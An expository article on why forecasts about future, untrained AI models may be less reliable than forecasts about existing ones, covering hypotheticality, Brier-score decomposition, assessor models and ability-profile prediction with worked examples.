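# Predicting AI systems that exist and AI systems that do not: why forecasts about future models are less reliable

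## Predicting a system that exists and one that does not

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) may concern a system that exists or one that hasn't been built. For example, someone might ask whether a chatbot will answer a request correctly, or whether a model trained with ten times as much computing power could. They can investigate the first question by giving the chatbot that request or fifty similar ones, or by looking up its test results. For the second, they have only a description of the model, so they can't test it.

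Here, an *actual system* is an AI system that exists when someone makes the forecast, so people can sample its behaviour. A *hypothetical system* does not yet exist, and the forecaster knows it by a specification (this design, this much data), by a rough expectation such as "the next generation", or only by a date. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues used the term *hypotheticality* for whether, and how far, a prediction concerns a system that does not yet exist. They circulated a first version of the article in October 2023 and published the final one in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. In the first version, they also claimed that predictions about hypothetical systems are generally harder. A good deal of planning depends on such predictions, from a company's decision to pay for a large training run to a government's guess about which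 jobs will shrink, so it matters whether the claim is true and for which quantities.

Predicting how an existing AI system will perform on a new task is different from predicting how a future system will perform. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes research, led by the University of Cambridge and published in *Nature*, that draws up an "ability profile" of an AI model and uses it to predict how the model will do on tasks, including unfamiliar ones. If the model already exists, anyone with access to it can check the prediction by running the task, even if the task is new to everybody.

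### How a language model comes into being

Most of the evidence on this subject concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the program, often billions of them. Before training starts, the developers choose the *hyperparameters*, including how many parameters the model will have, how much text it will train on, and how large a correction each training step may make (the learning rate).

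Then comes the main training run. The program works through an enormous body of text, computes its probabilities for each next token, and an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the token that really followed gets a higher probability. The *loss* is the average error in these predictions. For $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}).$$

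A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Lower is better, but a loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible with real text.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb for the main run is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of text needs about $6 \times 10^{10} \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The second opening question is ambiguous because "a model with ten times the compute" describes many hypothetical systems. Such a model could have 100 billion parameters and the same text, the same number of parameters and 2 trillion tokens, or a bit more than three times as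 much of each. These models would probably get different scores, so a forecaster has to say which one they mean, or at least assume that the developers will choose sensibly.

After the main run, the model continues text well but is not yet a good assistant. *Post-training* makes it one. Developers show it requests together with good answers (instruction tuning), and they let it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the parameters towards whatever scored well (reinforcement learning). This stage can change properties that the main run seemed to have settled. Zhou and colleagues recount that language models had been getting better at estimating their own chance of being right, and that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences then made those estimates markedly worse. So a forecast that covers only the main run may miss something users care about. A model's *recipe*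 is everything that determines how it is made: architecture, data, hyperparameters and post-training.

Finally, somebody tests the model on a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The model's *downstream accuracy* is the share of those tasks it gets right. Measuring loss during training takes almost no extra work, since the algorithm computes it anyway. Measuring accuracy requires a model to test (a copy saved partway through training will do), a way of asking the questions and a marking scheme, but accuracy is closer to what most people want to know.

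### The origin of the term

The article by Zhou and colleagues covers more than untrained models. They want a science of anticipating what they call validity indicators, which are measurable outcomes such as correctness, safety, energy use or response time. Their running example is a self-driving car about to set off for a foggy mountain. The passengers need to know whether the car will get them there safely, and somebody may be able to predict that from the fog and the bends in the road without predicting how the car will drive. The questions range from single cases like this one to where the whole field of AI will be in several years.

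They list several ways in which predictions can differ: the input the predictor gets, whether it predicts before or after the system has produced its output, granularity (whether the prediction covers one task, a whole benchmark, one system or many systems together), and horizon (the time between forecast and outcome). Hypotheticality, or whether the system exists yet, is rightly a separate item, since the others can vary without it. For example, a software firm that forecasts how many working hours its new AI assistant will save over the next six months is making a long-horizon prediction about a system that already exists.

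In October 2023 they introduced the idea by contrasting predictions about a property of an existing system with predictions about whether a model would have a certain capability if somebody trained it with given hyperparameters. They judged the second kind harder and gave the example that it is harder to forecast how next-generation AI will affect jobs than how GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, would affect programmers' productivity. Few people would dispute the example, but it changes the outcome and the scale as well as the system, moving from the output of one occupation to employment in general. It therefore does not show how much of the extra difficulty comes from the system not existing yet.

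A later revision put the notion formally. Write $S_t$ for the set of AI systems at time $t$, and $h$ for the horizon. A prediction is hypothetical when it concerns a system $s$ that belongs to the future set but not to the past one:

$$s \in S_{t+h}, \qquad s \notin S_{\le t}.$$

That definition does not mention difficulty. The journal version also drops the formula and defines hypotheticality as the possibility of putting questions to a predictor about systems that "do not exist or have not been seen". It does not restore the comparison either. This need not reflect a change of view, and the journal version does describe forecasts of technical progress and of effects on the labour market as difficult to varying degrees. But the paper's clearest case of hypotheticality is a scaling law (a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size, data and compute), and it describes the inputs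 in that case as highly predictive. Hypotheticality can therefore be separated from the claim about difficulty, and the notion is useful whether or not that claim is right.

### Putting a question about a missing system

Whether a predictor can be applied to a system that does not exist depends on how its inputs describe systems. Zhou and colleagues write a predictor as $\hat{p}(V \mid i, s)$, the estimated probability of an outcome $V$, such as a right answer, given a task $i$ and a system $s$. In one of their examples, the systems are agents that competed at navigation tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics. The predictor's only information about each agent is its identity, so it cannot be applied to an agent that never took part. In another example, the systems are four variants of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, used to clean up badly formatted data. Here $s$ includes the number of parameters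 and details of the architecture, and a forecaster can fill in those values for a model that nobody has trained.

The published figures for the four variants are enough for a small demonstration:

| Variant | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 52.4% |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 58.0% |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 62.5% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 68.9% |

A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of size gives a crude forecast of about 76% for a hypothetical model ten times as large as Davinci. Fitted to only the three smaller models, the line gives about 74% at Davinci's size of 175 billion parameters, which is five percentage points too high. Three or four data points are almost no evidence about forecasting in general, and the variants may differ in more than size. Still, most serious attempts to predict untrained models use the same method. They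 describe the system by numbers, find a pattern among systems that exist, and extend it.

The choice of predictor also matters. The original experiment used a random forest, which averages over many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by thresholds ("more than 100 billion parameters?"), so any model larger than Davinci ends up in the same branches as Davinci. If nothing else in the description changed, the forest would give the giant model the same estimate as Davinci, however large the giant model was.

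### Degrees of hypotheticality

Many cases fall between a chatbot on sale today and "AI in ten years," and they differ in what the forecaster has access to.

| System | What exists at the time of the forecast | What the forecaster can use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained but untested | The finished model | A test, as soon as somebody runs one |
| Fine-tuned variant of an existing model | The parent model | Tests of the parent, results of similar fine-tuning |
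| Half-trained | Copies of the parameters saved during the run | The loss so far, tests of the saved copies |
| Specified but untrained | A recipe, perhaps smaller models that follow it | Patterns across the smaller models |
| Unspecified next generation | Present and past generations | Trends, hints from developers |
| Whatever exists in ten years | A date | History, long trends, expert judgement |

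The untested model is an actual system. We may know as little about it as about an untrained one, but we would only need to test it to find out. A model that a company keeps private is similar. The company's staff can question it, but for outsiders it is about as inaccessible as a model that is only planned. The journal version's phrase "have not been seen" includes such models. Here they count as actual because they exist and the company could give outsiders access at any time.

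A question about a half-trained model can refer to the latest saved copy, which exists and can be tested now, or to the finished model, which is still hypothetical but becomes less so as training continues.

The largest step in the table is probably the one from a specified model to an unspecified next generation. Given a recipe $r$, a forecaster can make a *conditional forecast*: if somebody trains a model in this way, it will score this. Without the recipe they have to predict the recipe as well, and the forecast becomes an average over everything the developers might do:

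$$p(V) = \sum_r p(r)\, p(V \mid r).$$

The uncertainty then has two parts. If Var is variance and E is expected value, $\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid r)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[V \mid r])$. The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, for someone who knew the recipe. The second comes from not knowing the recipe, and it disappears only if all the likely recipes lead to the same expected score. Suppose a forecaster could predict the score of any given recipe with a standard deviation of 2 points, but the expected scores of the plausible recipes had a standard deviation of 6 points. The combined standard deviation would be $\sqrt{2^2 + 6^2}$, or about 6.3 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about what people will decide to build.

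The table isn't a ranking by difficulty, because a question about ten years from now often isn't about a particular system. It may be about whether *any* system will be able to do something, in which case the failure of one company's project hardly matters, or it may be about a total. Zhou and colleagues point out that long-term trends show up at large scales, for instance in the compute or energy that AI uses as a whole. A forecaster might predict such a total fairly well while having no idea what next year's model from a given developer will be like.

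### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a firm wants to predict how a model that has been on the market for months will perform with a web browser and access to the firm's database, which nobody has yet given it. The forecast concerns an existing system if "system" means the trained parameters, but a hypothetical one if it means the whole arrangement that does the work, including instructions and tools. The second meaning fits the purpose better, since the firm will rely on the whole arrangement and the same parameters can perform much better or worse with different tools. Still, an engineer might build the new arrangement in a day and sample its behaviour, whereas a large training run takes months and a great deal of money. The time and money needed to build a system are a better guide to these cases than whether it already exists.

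The *thinking budget*, the time a model spends working before it answers, raises a similar problem. Some recent models can vary this time, and they tend to do better with more of it. Zhou and colleagues would like to predict the effect for each request, so that a model doesn't spend a hundred seconds when five would yield a good answer. A prediction about a hundred seconds concerns an existing system, even if all the results so far come from runs of five or ten, because only a setting changes and the forecaster can try it out. But if the question is how the model would do with a year to think, and the forecast is due next week, nobody can sample the behaviour in time. The forecaster has to extrapolate from shorter runs, just as with an untrained model.

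People sometimes specify a model that nobody ever trains. The formula with the two sets would not count such a model as hypothetical, since it belongs to no future set of systems. That seems wrong, because much of this forecasting is about such models. A company planning its next large model, one of the examples in the article, compares many combinations of compute, data and size in order to build one of them. Its forecasts about the others also inform the decision, even though those systems are never built. The definition used here includes them, as does the wording of the journal version.

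Nobody can score those forecasts, because once the company has chosen a different plan, there is no outcome to compare with "If trained in this way, the model would have reached 70%." The forecasts that do get an outcome are a skewed sample. Suppose ten specifications would all score 70%, and the forecasts for them are unbiased but have random errors of about 3 points (again one standard deviation). If the company picks the specification with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about 74.6% on average, but the trained model will score 70%. Anyone who looked only at the models the company built would conclude that its forecasters exaggerate by four or five points, even though their method was sound and the gap came from choosing the highest forecast.

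Researchers can partly get around this problem by treating an existing system as if it were hypothetical. They hide its results, predict them from the other models, and compare, as with Davinci above. The predictor receives no results from the hidden model, just as it would receive none from a model that does not exist. But a researcher who already knows the hidden result can try several formulas and keep the one that happens to fit, perhaps without noticing. A dated forecast written before the training run began is better evidence.

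## What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A test of whether future AI systems are harder to predict than existing ones must compare forecasts that differ only in whether the system exists. The original examples, GPT-4's effect on programmers' productivity and next-generation AI's effect on jobs, do not meet this requirement because they also differ in outcome, scale and probably horizon.

| | GPT-4 and programmers | Next-generation AI and jobs |
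|---|---|---|
| System | Exists, and people can test it | Nobody has built it |
| Indicator | Output per hour of work | Employment |
| Granularity | Individual users in one occupation | A whole economy |
| Horizon | Perhaps months | Probably years |

The horizons are guesses, since Zhou and colleagues gave no dates. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) criticize similar mismatches in research on social prediction. Forecasting a film's revenue a few days ahead is very different from picking the next blockbuster months ahead, and they say success at easy tasks is misleading as evidence about hard ones. It is equally risky to attribute a hard task's difficulty to just one of its several features.

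A fairer pair of forecasts would differ only in the system. For example, a forecaster could predict how long programmers will take to complete the same set of tasks a year from now, with GPT-4 and with a successor that nobody has trained. Or they could predict how each system will affect programmers' employment in five years. A system cannot affect anything before it exists, so forecasts about hypothetical systems have a minimum horizon. Matching the horizons therefore means extending the forecast about the existing system.

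Economists face the same problem. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that such forecasts combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of how it will spread through the economy. They asked several groups of experts, and members of the public, to forecast American growth and employment, and then to do so again under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. Each scenario is meant to hold capabilities roughly fixed. The experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable systems, and less from different beliefs about the pace of progress. If errors follow the same pattern, much of the difficulty in the jobs example would remain even if forecasters knew exactly which systems were coming. That assumption could easily be wrong,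 since some experts can be right even when they disagree widely, and all of them can be wrong when they agree.

### Changing one thing at a time

A forecast about an existing model can have a longer horizon than one about a hypothetical model. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a language model writes a marketing speech, and the outcome of interest is the speech's long-term effect on sales. The model exists and the speech may be ready in a minute, but the sales figures could take a year. A model that finishes training next week is still hypothetical, yet a forecast of its benchmark score may have a horizon of eight days. The sales forecast could easily be harder. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, note that it is easier to predict how somebody will vote at the next election than three elections from now, and the voter exists in both cases.

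*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable existing language models are, writes predictability in terms of $p(V_{t+h} \mid H_{\le t})$, the probability of a valid outcome at time $t+h$ given the history up to $t$. In this notation, the horizon $h$ is separate from whether the history contains any behaviour of the system being predicted.

The granularity of a forecast can easily affect its accuracy more than whether the system already exists. Suppose a model answers each question of a certain type correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Even for a forecaster who knows this, the standard deviation is about 46 percentage points on a single answer, but only about 1.4 points on the average of a thousand answers. A forecaster might therefore predict the average score of a model that hasn't been trained yet more accurately than an existing model's result on one question.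 Small changes in the indicator also matter. Yan and Rahal give the example of asking whether somebody will have a child or when they will. A forecaster could likewise ask whether some model will reach 60% on a benchmark or when one will.

Information is the one thing that a fair comparison should not equalise completely. In *Limits to prediction*, the introductory notes to a Princeton course, Narayanan and Salganik (2020) warn that if books look more predictable than films, the reason may be that publishers collect more information before launch than studios do. That difference would distort a comparison of books and films, but here it is what the comparison is meant to study, because a hypothetical system has no test results of its own. The forecaster with an existing system should be free to test it, but both forecasters should otherwise have the same time, money and data on other models.

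Access to a model does not guarantee a good forecast. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by the researcher Nicholas Carlini that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance.

### A measure of unpredictability

"Harder" also needs a definition, preferably one that doesn't depend on how clever a particular forecaster happens to be. Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected score that any predictor in a given family can reach with a given budget. In slightly simplified notation,

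$$U_b = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathrm{E}\big[S(\hat{p}, V)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors that fit within the budget $b$, $V$ is the outcome, and $S$ is a scoring rule under which lower is better. The budget matters because a question may be hopeless for someone with an afternoon and easy for someone with a thousand test runs. If a larger budget only adds predictors to the family, it can never make the minimum worse.

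For outcomes that either happen ($V = 1$) or don't ($V = 0$), a common scoring rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 0.7 scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Now take a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and a perfect forecaster who knows this. Their expected score is

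$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21.$$

No other forecast does better on average. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the part of the expected score due to chance, and it is 0.21 for this coin regardless of the forecast. The term $(q-p)^2$ is the part due to ignorance, and it is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. Someone who believes the coin is fair has an expected score of $0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25$.

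Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Somebody who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains that a person who flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times learns much more about its bias, but the next flip stays as random as ever. If a forecaster uses the share of heads in $n$ earlier flips, the expected ignorance term is $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the probability of heads. For $p = 0.7$, this is 0.021 after ten flips and 0.00021 after a thousand. The same arithmetic applies to a model that succeeds at a type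 of task 70% of the time, provided the test tasks are a fair sample of the later ones.

Zhou and colleagues give an example using results from the navigation contest for AI agents mentioned earlier. Always predicting the most frequent outcome had a Brier score of 0.453, because it was wrong in 45.3% of cases. Always forecasting the overall success rate scored 0.248, which matches the formula, $0.453 \times 0.547 = 0.248$. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and adding three features of the task, such as the size and distance of the reward, lowered it to 0.154, so part of what looked like chance to the simpler predictors was due to missing information about the agents and tasks.

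Raw scores can mislead when the chance terms differ. Suppose an existing model gets half of its tasks right, apparently at random, and a forecaster knows this exactly. The expected score is 0.25. If a planned model will get 95% right and another forecaster guesses 80%, the expected score is $0.0475 + 0.0225 = 0.07$. The second score looks far better, even though the first forecaster had the right probability and the second did not. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) argues that the same accuracy means different things in problems with different limits, and that those limits are usually hard to find. The gap between a score and the best achievable one is a better measure of how a forecaster's knowledge is affected when the system does not yet exist.

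A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, because a forecast of zero chance of success gives a Brier score of zero every time. A comparison on tasks that both the existing and the planned model are certain to fail would therefore find no difference in predictability and would be useless as evidence. Zhou and colleagues also warn against mistaking simplicity for predictability. An image classifier that gives every picture the same label is very simple, but predicting where it will be wrong requires working out what is in the pictures.

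The line between chance and ignorance depends on what the forecaster can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, a training run usually starts from random parameter values and takes the text in a random order. The effect of these random choices is chance to a forecaster who knows only the training recipe, but after the run it is a fixed property of the model that tests can reveal. So both chance and ignorance may be greater when the system does not exist yet, and a fair comparison shouldn't subtract the extra chance as if it were a property of the task.

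*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) splits errors in much the same way, using forecasts of children's school grades at 15 from survey data up to age 9. The chosen outcome and the available information determine what the paper calls irreducible error, so it falls only if the task changes. One boy, called Charles in the paper, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but an actual one of 1.75, because in the term that counted he was doing online school from the basement and often playing video games there. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that. A developer's decision to change the training data halfway through a run is likewise missing from the information available when the forecast is made.

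The Brier score works for yes-or-no outcomes. Forecasts of hours saved or jobs lost require another rule, such as squared error, which gives scores in squared hours or squared jobs. Researchers can convert the scores into shares of variance explained, but those shares depend on how widely the outcomes vary. Narayanan and Salganik call direct numerical comparisons between domains meaningless for reasons like these, so "harder to predict" has a clear meaning only when the indicator stays the same.

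### The argument in four premises

Zhou and colleagues did not spell out an argument for their claim. A natural reconstruction goes like this:

1. Nobody can sample the behaviour of a hypothetical system.
2. A predictor of that behaviour has to extrapolate beyond the systems that its makers fitted it to.
3. Forecasters often do not know the system's specification.
4. Forecasts of social effects add further uncertain links between the system's behaviour and the outcome.

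So, other things equal, forecasts about hypothetical systems have larger errors.

The claim that forecasts about unbuilt systems are less reliable "other things equal" is narrower than the claim that they are "generally" less reliable. If most questions about unbuilt systems cover long horizons and whole economies, the forecasts will generally be worse even if the system's existence makes no difference to accuracy.

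The premise about sampling is true by definition, but an observation could count against the assumption that samples help. Martin and colleagues report that forecasts of a film's total revenue or a post's popularity improve greatly once forecasters have seen the opening weekend or the first shares, which they call "peeking". The parallel isn't exact, because early success can cause later success for films and posts, whereas a test of a model usually just reveals what the model is like. Researchers could check the assumption for AI by giving one group of forecasters a model's test results and hiding them from another group. If both groups predicted the model's later behaviour equally well, the lack of samples would hardly matter for that indicator.

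Forecasting a model that cannot yet be sampled does not always require extrapolation. A planned model with 20 billion parameters may fall well within the range of existing ones, between 7 and 175 billion, while a forecaster who asks an existing model to do an unfamiliar kind of task does have to extrapolate. *As good as it gets?* cites the criterion that a result is predictable if it has recurred consistently under a known range of conditions. A new scale is a new condition, but the pattern may have held through many such changes before. If predictors' errors were no larger for models well outside the range of the fitted ones than for models inside it, that would count against the premise. This may well happen for some quantities. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that scaling laws hold across many orders of magnitude, which lets researchers extrapolate past the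 largest current models, but notes that researchers still choose hyperparameters largely by search and intuition.

Unknown specifications would not explain why forecasts about future models are less reliable if forecasters who knew the specifications did no better than those who knew only that a new generation was coming. That could happen if rival developers with different designs reached about the same scores at about the same time. Outsiders often don't know the specifications of existing models either, but they can partly make up for this by testing the models.

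The premise about social effects is the weakest part of the argument because it also applies to existing systems. Narayanan and Salganik list reasons why social outcomes are hard to predict, including sudden shocks, relationships that drift over time, and people who change the outcome by acting on the prediction. If students avoid programming because of a forecast that AI will take programmers' jobs, the outcome is about as hard to predict whether or not the AI is already on sale.

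Adding links between a system's capability and the predicted outcome can shrink the relative gap in error between forecasts about existing and hypothetical systems. Suppose an effect on jobs is the product of what a system can do, how widely firms adopt it, and how many jobs each use displaces, with independent errors on a logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation for capability is 0.1 with an existing system and 0.4 with a hypothetical one, and is 0.5 for each of the other two factors in both cases, the combined standard deviations are $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25} \approx 0.71$ and $\sqrt{0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25} \approx 0.81$. Quadrupling the error about capability therefore increases the error about jobs by only about 14%.

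The later links support the conclusion only if they are more uncertain when the system is unfamiliar. That is plausible, and Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts varied more under the rapid scenario, though this again measures disagreement rather than error. The premise would be weaker if forecasters predicted the economic effects of new systems as accurately as the systems' behaviour, relative to a simple baseline for each. Total employment would be a poor test because it usually changes little from year to year, so a forecast of "no change" can look excellent. The forecast has to be about the difference AI makes to employment, and nobody can observe the same economy without the AI.

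## Predicting what an existing system will do

Nobody can sample the behaviour of a hypothetical system, but this matters only if samples improve forecasts. For existing systems, researchers can measure how much samples help by comparing forecasts based on a system's own record with forecasts based only on other systems' records. The usual tool is an *assessor*, a second model trained on an AI system's past successes and failures to estimate that system's chance of success on the next task.

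To build an assessor, researchers give the AI system many tasks, mark each answer right or wrong, and describe each task by features such as its length or subject. They then train the assessor to predict the marks from the features. The assessor usually can't do the tasks itself. It estimates whether the other system will succeed, and it can do so before that system starts, unlike a checker that looks at a finished answer.

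### What a system's own record is worth

In the navigation contest for AI agents mentioned earlier, forecasts were more accurate when they used each agent's own success rate instead of the overall rate. Their Brier score fell from 0.248 to 0.176 in the results that Zhou and colleagues take from Burnell and colleagues (2022). Information about the tasks added less. Even a decision-tree program given the agent's identity and every recorded feature of the task only reached 0.148.

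The first drop, of 0.072, measures the value of the particular agent's record. Someone forecasting a planned agent has no such record, and if they know nothing else about the agent, they can do no better than 0.248.

Write $p_a$ for the success rate of agent $a$ and $\bar{p}$ for the overall rate, and suppose that every agent attempted equally many tasks. The expected score from using each agent's own rate is then

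$$\mathrm{E}[p_a(1-p_a)] = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) - \mathrm{Var}(p_a).$$

So the benefit of having the record exactly equals the variance of the agents' success rates, which here is 0.072 (a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points). These agents differed widely. If they had all succeeded about equally often, a forecaster who had never seen a particular agent would have done almost as well as one who had. A lack of samples therefore hurts forecasts most when systems differ a lot in ways their descriptions don't reveal.

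A short record is often enough. After $n$ trial tasks, a forecast from the agent's own rate has an expected score of about $0.176 \times (1 + 1/n)$, because of the sampling error worked out earlier. The expected score is 0.264 after two trials, 0.235 after three and 0.194 after ten. A forecast from three trials is better than one from the average of all the agents, and a forecast from ten gives about three quarters of the full gain, provided the trial tasks are a fair sample of the later ones.

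Testers with access to a system can quickly learn how it typically performs, but they can take a long time to find the rare failures that matter most for safety. If a system fails once in a thousand tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The 0.072 figure probably overestimates what a forecaster loses when the system doesn't exist, because a developer planning a new agent would know its design and could look at similar agents. The analysis also doesn't include a forecast that used the task features without the agent's identity, which might have done better than 0.248. The benefit also varies between systems. One contestant, Sparklemotion, succeeded more often than another, Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict.

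### Rejecting requests that will probably fail

In 2022 several of the same researchers built an assessor for the four GPT-3 variants that cleaned up badly formatted data, to avoid paying for requests the model would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that they rejected every request the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

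Without the filter, 55.2% of the answers were correct. Out of 1,000 requests, the filter would have stopped about 206 of the 448 failures and 8 of the 552 successes, raising the share of correct answers to 69.2%. The assessor was too pessimistic about the rejected requests. It had given each of them less than a 1% chance of success, but about 4% would have succeeded. More than half of the failures would still have got through. A higher threshold would have stopped more of them but also lost more correct answers.

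GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor than the assessor. Forecasts based on the model's confidence had Brier scores of 0.096 for the largest variant and 0.122 for the smallest, compared with 0.125 and 0.144 for the assessor. But a user has to pay to run the model to get its confidence, so this method doesn't save money, and it can't be used for a model that hasn't been trained.

This work is old and covers one narrow kind of clerical task. An assessor that recognises messy date formats might be useless for chemistry questions, and people now use the same language model for both tasks.

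### Describing any task by its demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* addresses this problem by describing all text tasks with the same features. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, which was later published in *Nature*.

The researchers first wrote 18 rubrics, each of which grades one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five concern knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two grade how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question at each extra level. One person in a hundred might manage a level 3 question, and one in ten thousand a level 5 question. A nineteenth feature is the chance that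 a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

They then had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 grades. To check these, five people graded samples by hand and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o agreed with their final grades about as well as they had agreed with each other before the meeting. All five had co-written the paper, so this doesn't show that people outside the team would read the rubrics the same way.

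Next, they gave the questions to 15 language models and worked out an *ability profile* for each. For each ability, they kept the questions on which no other demand was higher, plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand, and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The ability score is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Adding many copies of the hardest ones would lower it to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3.

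A profile gives a rough forecast without any further training. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its second ability is too low. The preprint turns this idea into a formula. It puts each difference between ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$ through the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and takes a generalised mean of the results:

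$$S = \left(\frac{1}{19}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r + g^r\right)\right)^{1/r},$$

where $g$ is the chance of guessing correctly and $r$ sets how heavily the weakest ability counts. In the example with four abilities, and without the guessing term, an ordinary average ($r = 1$) gives 0.67 and a geometric mean ($r = 0$) gives 0.52. Neither is a confident forecast of failure, so it's not surprising that the formula's probabilities turned out to be poorly calibrated. But it needs only a profile, and a forecaster could enter a guessed profile for a model that doesn't exist.

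The main assessor is a random forest that takes a question's 19 features as input. The researchers trained a separate one for each language model on that model's results. They compared these assessors with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small language model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

To score the forecasts, they used a measure called AUROC. Take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave the first a higher chance of success, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. They tested the assessors on questions of the kinds used in training, on entirely new tasks, and on entirely new benchmarks. These are averages over the 15 models that give more weight to the more accurate ones:

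| Questions to predict | 19 features | Word summary | Fine-tuned model | Unusualness, length and guessing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.742 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 | 0.701 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 | 0.644 |

The fine-tuned model did as well as the 19 features on familiar kinds of question, but it took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the features. The rubrics were more useful on new benchmarks, where the word summary was worse than chance. The probabilities from the 19 features were also closer to the observed success rates. On new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

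The last column of the table shows that much of the predictability came from how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess. None of these is an ability that the benchmarks are meant to measure.

Forecasts for new benchmarks worsened most for the strongest model in the set, OpenAI's o1. Its AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar kinds of question to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. The preprint attributes the general decline to combinations of demands that the training questions did not cover, and to a shortage of questions hard enough that the best models fail them. This shortage would probably be worse for newer models, which are much stronger than o1, unless somebody added harder questions. Even thousands of results from an existing system are less helpful when the next task is unlike the earlier ones. The forecaster then has to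 extrapolate, as with a hypothetical system, but across tasks rather than systems.

The questions were also cleaner than most everyday requests. The researchers left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, then removed over a quarter of the remaining questions, mainly because GPT-4o had rated them as wrong, subjective or ambiguous, or because two grading models disagreed about an answer. Such filtering makes sense for measuring ability, but users do ask ambiguous questions, and the assessor may not predict the answers to those as well.

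Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, reports that its predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This figure may be based on the preprint's AUROC, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the Llama model. If so, "accuracy" is misleading, because an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right. A forecaster who always predicted success for GPT-4o would have been right 71% of the time with an AUROC of only 0.5. Those preprint AUROCs also come from familiar kinds of question, whereas Microsoft describes predictions for new tasks.

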